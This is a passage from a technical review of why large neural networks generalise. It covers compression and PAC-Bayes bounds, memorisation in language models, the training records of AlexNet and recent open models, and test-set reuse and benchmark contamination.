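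Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence can fail even for a linear classifier. Their inputs have a few informative features and a very large number of noise features. One gradient step from zero gives weights equal to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. For a training example, the informative features move the score 4 units towards the correct label, and the noise features move it about another 32 units because the weights contain that example's own noise. For a new example, the noise features add almost nothing, but the 4 units from the informative features are enough to classify it correctly.

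Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a dataset exactly as likely as the original, but the score is now about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Uniform convergence requires the error on a dataset to be close to the true error for every typical dataset and every function that training might choose. Both datasets are typical, so the bound on the gap between the two errors has to be close to 1. This holds even if the bound covers only functions that training actually finds, all of which have a tiny true error.

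The same thing happened with a network of 100,000 hidden units trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When the researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They don't rule out that uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights would give a simple classifier with a good bound, but no such bound can carry over to the original classifier.

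Measures of weight size can also change for reasons unrelated to generalisation. In the 2025 paper *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the norm on small training sets from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while the test error barely changed.

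### Charging for the function that training chose

The countable-hypothesis bound gives some functions a tighter limit than others. Before seeing the data, give each function h that the network could compute a share P(h), with all the shares adding up to at most 1. (A computer stores weights with finite precision, so it is possible to list these functions.) For any one function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Choose t for each function so that this probability equals P(h)δ. The probability that any function at all breaks its limit is then at most the sum of these terms, which is no more than δ. The limits therefore hold for whichever function training picks:

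$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The shares don't have to play any part in training, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. A common choice is P(h) = 2^(−C), where C is the size in bits of a compressed file that describes the network. Short files can have large shares because there are few of them. (The file also has to mark its own end, which adds a little to C.)

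With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. For a network compressed to 8,000 bits, ln(1/P(h)) is 8,000 × 0.693, or 5,545, and the gap is √(5,548/100,000), or about 0.24. If the network misclassifies 5% of its training examples, its true error is at most about 29%. Ten million uncompressed parameters of 32 bits each take 320 million bits, which makes the gap about 47. An error rate can't exceed 1, so that bound is vacuous.

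For the bound to guarantee better accuracy than guessing on CIFAR-10, even a network with no training errors must be described in at most about 117,000 bits, or 0.012 bits for each of ten million parameters. A network that fits random labels can't be compressed that far on average. Fifty thousand random labels drawn from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and anyone with the images and the network could recover every label, so a file describing the network must on average be at least that long. At that length, the bound on the gap between training and test error is at least 1.07. With real labels a much shorter file may be enough, so this bound can distinguish learning a pattern from memorising noise.

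PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the 1990s, extend the idea from one network to a distribution Q over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) P is now a prior distribution, fixed before seeing the data. With both errors averaged over Q, the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. Suppose P makes a weight equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value in an interval of length 0.5. If Q is uniform on that interval, the weight adds ln(2/0.5) = 1.39 to the divergence, or 2 bits instead of 32. If every value works, the weight adds nothing. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore favour solutions that still work when their weights change. But even 2 bits for each of ten million weights would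 give a gap of about 12, so the bound is useful only if most of the weights hardly matter.

### Results for image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound of this kind for a deep network in 2017. They searched for a distribution with a low bound and obtained a maximum error of 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed ordinary trained networks and obtained an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing gives 99.9% error. The paper describes its bounds as "far from tight", but adds that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kilobytes. The countable-hypothesis formula would then bound the error at about 36%, close to the actual 30%.

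Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made their networks compressible during training by writing the weights as θ₀ + Bz. Here θ₀ is the random starting point, B is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of numbers much shorter than the list of weights. Training changes only z. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and B, so the compressed file needs only z, with its entries rounded to a few possible values. Their best file for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes. The table gives their upper bounds on the error, in per cent, with 95% confidence.

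| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed in advance | Prior from another dataset | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

The 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 error is the best known of these results, but it explains the least about generalisation. To get it, Lotfi and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on part of the training data. They then used the rest to bound the error of a second network, described by its difference from the first. The difference took almost no information to describe, so the bound was nearly the same as testing the first network on held-out images. They write that a low error on held-out data is "no explanation for generalization at all". The bound that covers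 all of the learning is 58.2%, while well-trained networks misclassify about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

The looser bounds still change in sensible ways when the data change. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 parameters. The convolutional network lost this advantage after the researchers shuffled the pixels. After they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every length of z.

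Lotfi and colleagues also compared training on small batches with training on the whole dataset at once. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they obtained upper bounds on error of 74.7% with small batches and 75.3% with the whole dataset, and concluded that noise from small batches isn't needed to understand why networks generalise. However, Geiping and colleagues found that actual accuracy differed by only a few percentage points once full-batch training had enough steps, and bounds near 75% are too loose to detect differences that small.

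### Results for language models

The loss of a language model has no upper limit, since the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing each prediction with a uniform guess over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}} + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

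With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss can't exceed 18.9 bits per token. The gap in the bound is the earlier square root multiplied by the range of the loss. The researchers counted whole documents as the independent examples because neighbouring tokens depend on one another.

For a compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the upper bound on loss was 12.12 bits per token, which is lower than the 15.62 from guessing. The bound for the original model was a vacuous 70.76. But compression raised the model's loss on new text from 4.35 to 10.53 bits per token, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

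Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used tokens instead of documents as the unit of data. They relied on a martingale theorem that allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can remain informative even when the model file is many billions of bits, so they could take publicly available models and round the weights to about 2 bits each. For the LLaMA2 models, which write fluent text, the upper bounds were 4.28 bits per token at 7 billion parameters, 4.51 at 13 billion and 6.39 at 70 billion. Random guessing would give 14.97.

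The guarantee applies only to new continuations of contexts already in the dataset, not to new contexts. It does capture more than simple word statistics, though. On a smaller dataset, compressed GPT-2 had an upper bound of 7.6 bits, while the best result for a table of which tokens tend to follow which was 10.5 bits.

In the same study, researchers trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and others random. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much sooner than the formula-based ones. A bound that improves as the model's file shrinks therefore reflects little of the model's memorised facts, although many language tasks need them.

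### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His first reason is that simple models also show the supposedly mysterious behaviour. A polynomial of order 150, with the same kind of penalty as his smaller polynomial, follows structured data sensibly but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some labels altered and still predict reasonably well, though its predictions get steadily worse as more labels are altered.

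His second reason is that the theory already existed. Countable-hypothesis bounds date from the 1980s and PAC-Bayes bounds from the 1990s. In both, the penalty depends on the function that training chose, not on the range of functions it could have chosen. A model can therefore be arbitrarily flexible and still generalise, provided it has a soft preference for simple functions and a simple function fits the data.

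Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such large networks are simple. They also said that a good measure must give different results for real and random labels. Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure, and it does meet this requirement. But in 2016 nobody had shown that a large trained network could be compressed enough for these bounds to be useful, and the first non-vacuous results came a year later. Wilson is right that the inequalities were old, but Zhang and colleagues were right that the capacity measures most people relied on had failed and that the evidence for a better one was missing.

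Wilson's further claim, that recent bounds get tighter as models grow, has weaker support. He cites three papers he co-wrote. The 2022 paper on images lists as a limitation that its bounds favour smaller models. In the 2023 paper, the ceiling was 12.12 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and between 11.95 and 12.10 for four larger ones, and the bounds on how often the top guess is wrong showed no clear trend with size. In the 2024 paper, the ceilings rose with size within both the GPT-2 and LLaMA2 families. At 2 bits per weight, a model with ten times as many parameters has a gap about 3.2 times as large, which can outweigh its lower training loss. Wilson also cites a 2025 paper by Marc Finzi and colleagues, whose bounds he says describe the Chinchilla scaling law.

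Zhang and Louis doubt that even tight compression bounds explain much. When they examined the 2022 method, the compressed network made many errors even on its training data, and these errors increased as the training set grew. They therefore made up most of the bound on error. The compressed size was also almost the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ in difficulty, and for every amount of data. This may be partly because Zhang and Louis seem to have fixed the length of z for each comparison, while Lotfi and colleagues adjusted it to get the best bound.

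They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the probability that random weights fit the training data. It ranked three image datasets in the right order of difficulty and rose steadily as more labels were corrupted. But they compute it with a Gaussian process, so it can't capture the effect of the training algorithm or learned features.

A bound also doesn't explain why training finds a compressible network. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers ensured compressibility by training only a short list of numbers, which is itself a strong countermeasure. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid this problem because the developers had trained those models in the ordinary way. But a model could compress well because of weight decay, gradient descent, the architecture or simple patterns in the data, and the bound would be the same. Such bounds are therefore compatible with the claim that countermeasures explain generalisation,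 but are not evidence for it.

Wilson accepts that it is an open question why larger models should have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He suggests that as a network grows, solutions that tolerate changes to their weights make up a larger share of all the solutions that fit the training data, citing the guess-and-check experiments by Chiang and colleagues. Peleg and Hein's later comparison weakens that support, because their guessed networks hardly improved with width.

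### Networks drawn at random from those that fit

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang proved how well a randomly chosen exact fit must generalise. Their learner considers every setting of the weights, within fixed limits, for a network of width W and depth D. It picks one uniformly at random from those that match all n training labels to within a small tolerance. Suppose that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, matches the true function to within half that tolerance. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the chosen network misses by more than the tolerance is at most of the order of

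$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound holds for every small network that explains the data, so the best one sets the rate, and nobody needs to know what it is.

The proof compares the volume of weight space taken up by bad networks that fit the examples with the volume taken up by good networks. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, so few bad networks fit them all when n is large. There are many good networks because a large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. In each layer of W units, w units copy the small network and the others stay switched off. The weights leading out of a switched-off unit can take any value, since they always multiply zero. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, about 990,000 of the million weights between two layers are free, and only 10,000 have to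 stay in a narrow range. Earlier proofs of this kind allowed each weight only a limited set of values. With continuous weights, small changes can grow from layer to layer. This growth produces the factor d, though the factor is much milder for some small networks.

The guarantee still gets worse as the large network grows. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, their product is 300,000, so an error of 10% would require about 3 million examples before constants and logarithms. This is far fewer than a bound based on the network's roughly 10 million weights would require, and doubling the width doubles the number instead of quadrupling it. The theorem helps to explain why excess size does limited harm, but it doesn't explain why a larger network would predict better than a smaller one.

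Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the labels by a limited amount. The random network has to fit these wrong labels too, and the rate becomes

$$\frac{W\,(wD+m)\,d}{n}$$

If the number of wrong labels stays small compared with n, the error can still approach zero. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong and the depth grows in proportion to n, the guaranteed error levels off at around Wε. This resembles the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues described. With a width W of 1,000, the guarantee is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. The guarantee also holds only over a range of dataset sizes, because a logarithm in the full formula eventually weakens it as n increases.

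Nobody can run this learner on a dataset of useful size, because the number of random guesses needed to find weights that fit grows exponentially with the number of examples. A faster search might not sample uniformly from the networks that fit. The theorem applies to trained networks only to the extent that gradient descent resembles a random draw from the exact fits, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it found fits that generalised better than random ones.

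## Training records and test results of widely used models

Practitioners most often cite a list of models that worked as evidence for large networks. The list usually begins with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and now ends with language models, which developers train very differently.

### AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Specifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so the labels total about 12 million bits. The network could have memorised every label by storing a fifth of a bit in each parameter.

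The main defence against overfitting in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" was data augmentation. The researchers cut random 224-by-224-pixel patches from 256-by-256-pixel images and mirrored some of them, which gave about 2,048 versions of each photograph. They report that without this, "substantial overfitting" would have forced them to use much smaller networks. They also varied the colour and intensity of the light in the images, which lowered the error by more than one percentage point.

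Dropout switched off half the units at random in two of the three fully connected layers, where most of the weights are. It made training take about twice as many steps, but without it the network again overfitted substantially. Training also used a small weight decay of 0.0005, which lowered the error on the training data. So even in 2012 weight decay was partly helping the network to fit the data, an effect D'Angelo and colleagues later found in language models.

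Training lasted about 90 epochs. In the contest, one network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 18.2% of images. An average of five networks brought this down to 16.4%, and an average of seven, two of them pretrained on a larger set of photographs, to 15.3%. The runner-up's error was 26.2%. (The 83.6% accuracy for AlexNet that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues compared with Inception matches the average of five, so it already included an ensemble.)

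AlexNet's result was a striking success for a large network with countermeasures, but the runner-up used a different method, so the contest did not compare AlexNet with a smaller, equally well-tuned network. The description "substantial overfitting" also gives no figure. Zhang and colleagues later measured the effect in a different network, Inception, which lost 18 points on ImageNet without its countermeasures. AlexNet's design clearly mattered too, since removing any of the middle convolutional layers lowered accuracy by about two points, even though each convolutional layer held at most 1% of the parameters.

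### Language models that see most text once

AlexNet had 50 parameters for every photograph in its training set and processed each photograph about 90 times during training. Recent open language models were trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5 billion | 4 trillion | 2,700 |
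| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 850 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 |

The figures for OLMo 2 are its official settings, listed in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026). Those for its successor come from the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives SmolLM3's token total, which includes 3.2 trillion tokens from later stages of training. All four models were trained on far more than the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models trained for longer take less compute to run than larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

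The countermeasures in these recipes are modest. Dropout has largely disappeared from published recipes. OLMo 2 1B used the customary weight decay of 0.1, and neither it nor Olmo 3 applied any to the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The value of 0.1 seems to be more of a habit than a tuned choice, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the decay with the lowest pretraining loss can be higher, depending on how the model is trained. Kim and colleagues found that training on repeated text requires much stronger weight decay, and in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) even a model with 30 million parameters needed a decay as high as 1.6.

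The software developers use was also designed for a single pass through the training data. Min surveyed the default settings of nine open training stacks, the code used to train language models.

| Setting | What the nine stacks do by default |
|---|---|
| Order of repeated text | Two keep it fixed, four shuffle the sequences, three cut the documents into new sequences |
| Weight decay on the input embeddings | Five apply it, four do not |
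| One shared table for reading and producing tokens | Two share it, five do not, two leave it to the model |

Megatron-LM is the only stack whose defaults match all of Min's recommendations for repeated text. The three ways of ordering the text are equivalent in a single pass, so nobody had much reason to choose between them.

Training on each text only once removes the usual opportunity to overfit. When every batch is new, the loss on it just before the weights change is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, and memorising earlier batches doesn't lower it. In practice some text is repeated, because web text contains duplicates and developers reuse their best sources on purpose. Published token totals don't always show how much was repeated. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B trained on 8 trillion tokens and then 1 trillion more, which may have been new text or part of a second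 pass.

Still, the data protect these models from overfitting far more than weight decay does, so their success is weak evidence that countermeasures explain generalisation. The explanation could still hold if collecting more text counted as a countermeasure, but it would then mean little more than that models predict better with more data, which is consistent with the older statistical advice.

Between AlexNet and Olmo 3, developers changed nearly everything at once, so no one can tell from the records what effect each change had. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated some of these changes at a small scale. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

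At the study's largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, using better text was equivalent to multiplying computation by 12.0, and using better recipes was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. A recipe includes the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and settings such as weight decay, so countermeasures against overfitting can account for only part of the 3.7-fold gain. The benchmark scores are noisy, though, and the budget is tiny by commercial standards.

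Developers publish very little about how they train the strongest models. Even for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI gives the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens". Recently, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's. Both plot loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart but wanted training computation on the horizontal axis. A fall in loss over time could come from more text, cleaner text, larger models or stronger regularisation, so these curves don't help establish whether countermeasures against overfitting explain generalisation.

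### Teaching a skill or fitting a model

If large language models are not overparameterised, why they don't overfit may be the wrong question. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues something close to this in an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He thinks training a modern network is more like teaching mathematics to a student than fitting a curve, even though the code does fit a curve.

He compares what one would expect in each case. Someone fitting a statistical model expects irrelevant or mixed data to make the job harder. Returns should diminish, because halving the error typically takes four times as many examples. The result should also depend heavily on the exact loss and dataset. A student, by contrast, benefits from varied exercises, sometimes grasps a concept suddenly, learns much the same thing from different textbooks, and can apply the skill to problems outside the course.

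Barak's main evidence is self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of its input. A linear classifier then uses the network's internal features for a labelled task, and only this small last step fits the labels. More varied data generally improve the features, and several training losses produce similar ones. In one experiment, he and his colleagues joined the first layers of a self-supervised network to the last layers of a supervised one, with little loss of accuracy.

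He concludes that deep networks are special because of their absolute size, and that overparameterisation, or size relative to the data, isn't crucial. He cites the deep bootstrap experiment, in which networks trained repeatedly on a limited dataset behaved much like networks given new examples at every step, until the first group began to overfit. On this view, the countermeasures mainly delay the point at which the two groups start to behave differently.

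There are good reasons to resist the analogy with students, including the effect of repetition. Barak mentions that students who repeat a type of problem come to do it automatically, but the language models that Yang and colleagues trained on repeated text got worse after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. A statistician would expect this decline, and countermeasures against overfitting matter most when models are trained on repeated text.

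Patel and Han's results also count against Barak's claim that raw resources matter more than the choice of a reasonable dataset, since better text improved results as much as a twelvefold increase in computation. Commercial budgets have grown by more than that, so he may still be right about the largest models. The sudden gains in ability are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model must get ten tokens in a row right to solve a problem. If its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem jumps from 11% to 60%. Barak himself notes that his curves for Google's PaLM model include only three model sizes.

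The analogy also gives no numbers, so an engineer can't use it to choose a weight decay or decide how many epochs are too many. The scaling laws for repeated text are at least an attempt to provide such numbers. Barak himself calls the student metaphor "hardly perfect" and suspects that no complete theory of deep learning exists. He argues persuasively that a single-pass language model is a poor example of the puzzle about overparameterised networks, but that doesn't explain why the image classifiers generalise even though they could memorise all their training data.

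### How much a language model memorises

A model can have too few parameters to memorise its whole dataset and still memorise parts of it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this in bits. They compared the probability p that a trained model gives a piece of text x with the probability q that a reference model gives it. The reference model stands for general knowledge of the language. The amount memorised is

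$$\log_2\frac{\max\big(p(x),\,q(x)\big)}{q(x)}$$

If the reference gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. This comparison is a better test of memorisation than whether a model can reproduce a text, because a model that correctly completes a sum may never have seen it.

The first experiments trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such data contain no general patterns, so any information a model stores about them is memorised. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised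 the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These models were trained on their data many times over. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which models stored less information when the data was repeated less often. The models in the experiment stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each invented biographical fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times.

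At 3.6 bits per parameter, Olmo 3 7B could memorise roughly 25 billion bits, or 0.004 bits for each of its 5.9 trillion training tokens. AlexNet, by contrast, had room for every training label many times over if its parameters could store a similar amount. If an average token contains 3 bits that can't be predicted from general knowledge of the language, Olmo 3 7B could still hold about 8 billion tokens word for word, provided it stored nothing else. That is 0.14% of its training text, or enough to fill some 80,000 books. A model can therefore be far too small to overfit its data as a whole and still reproduce a good deal of it.

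On real text, Morris and colleagues found that memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until it filled the model's capacity. After that, the model memorised less about each sequence, and its loss on new text began to fall. They suggest that a model without room for every sequence has to save space by storing what the sequences have in common. This is plausible, but it can't be the only way networks learn to generalise, because the small Inception could memorise random labels for all of CIFAR-10 and still generalised well when trained on the real ones.

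### Duplicates and rare examples

How often a text appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorises it. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates carefully, because cutting web text into short pieces would otherwise have made 1% to 2% of the sequences duplicates, enough to distort the measurement. They then gave their models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence to see whether they would produce the rest. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training sequence, but those trained on large ones completed training sequences about as often as sequences they had never seen, so general knowledge of the language could account for all their successes.

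Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text without duplicates produced memorised passages about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. Removing duplicates is one of the few countermeasures that clearly has an effect in single-pass training, because a duplicated page is in effect repeated for many epochs.

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner often has to memorise to predict well, because natural data contain many rare types of example. For instance, if 20,000 rare kinds of object each account for one photograph in 100,000 on average, about 37% of these kinds, or 7,400, will appear exactly once in a training set of 100,000 photographs. Together, those 7,400 kinds make up 7.4% of new photographs.

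A learner that dismisses every lone example as a probable mistake will get most of that 7.4% wrong, while one that memorises them can get many right, because a new photograph of an unusual bird looks more like the old one than like anything else. The learner can't tell in advance which lone examples are rare birds and which are wrongly labelled, so it does best to memorise both and accept some harm from the errors. Feldman proved a version of this under assumptions about how the frequencies are distributed.

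This explains how memorisation and generalisation can coexist. The explanation is close to the rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues, but in their model recalling the facts was a goal in itself, whereas here memorising an example improves predictions about new ones. This explanation also suggests that strong countermeasures will harm rare cases most, and average accuracy can hide this harm.

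### Reused test sets and leaked questions

The accuracies in these records are unbiased only if the test data had no influence on the model. Researchers mildly violated this condition for years by testing thousands of networks on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images and publishing the best. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 95% and make independent mistakes on 10,000 test images. The best will score about 95.7% by luck. If researchers also tune their designs to the test set, the overestimate could be larger, and large networks might have less of an advantage than their scores suggest.

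Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by building new test sets for both datasets, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, however, and each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If designers had been exploiting quirks of the old test set, the newest and best networks should have lost the most accuracy. Recht's group concluded that the drop was probably due to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. Windows on Theory counts the pattern as support for the teaching analogy, because each image seems to have a level of difficulty and each classifier a level of skill.

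Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year from more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. Few competitions showed much sign of overfitting to the visible part. The progress from AlexNet to later image networks was therefore real, although the falls in accuracy show how much a small change in the source of the data can affect results.

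Language models have a more serious problem, because their training text may contain the test questions and answers. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some model families scored several points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

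Developers also openly train for particular benchmarks. The last stages of SmolLM3's training included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set and exercises built on the rules of IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions. The test questions themselves are excluded, so this isn't cheating, but a score on either benchmark then partly measures practice on that kind of question and is weaker evidence of how the model would do on other kinds.

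Leaks are hard to detect from outside. The usual check is whether a model's loss on a text is suspiciously low. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well this check works. It predicts that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the check does no better than guessing on an average piece of training text. The formula is only approximate, since its predictions for two GPT-2 models were off by 0.4 to 9 points on a scale where guessing scores 50. A benchmark question copied onto hundreds of websites should also be easier to detect than an average piece of text.

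A private test set avoids most of this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its published losses on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Public copies of the answers are unlikely to have affected those figures, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.
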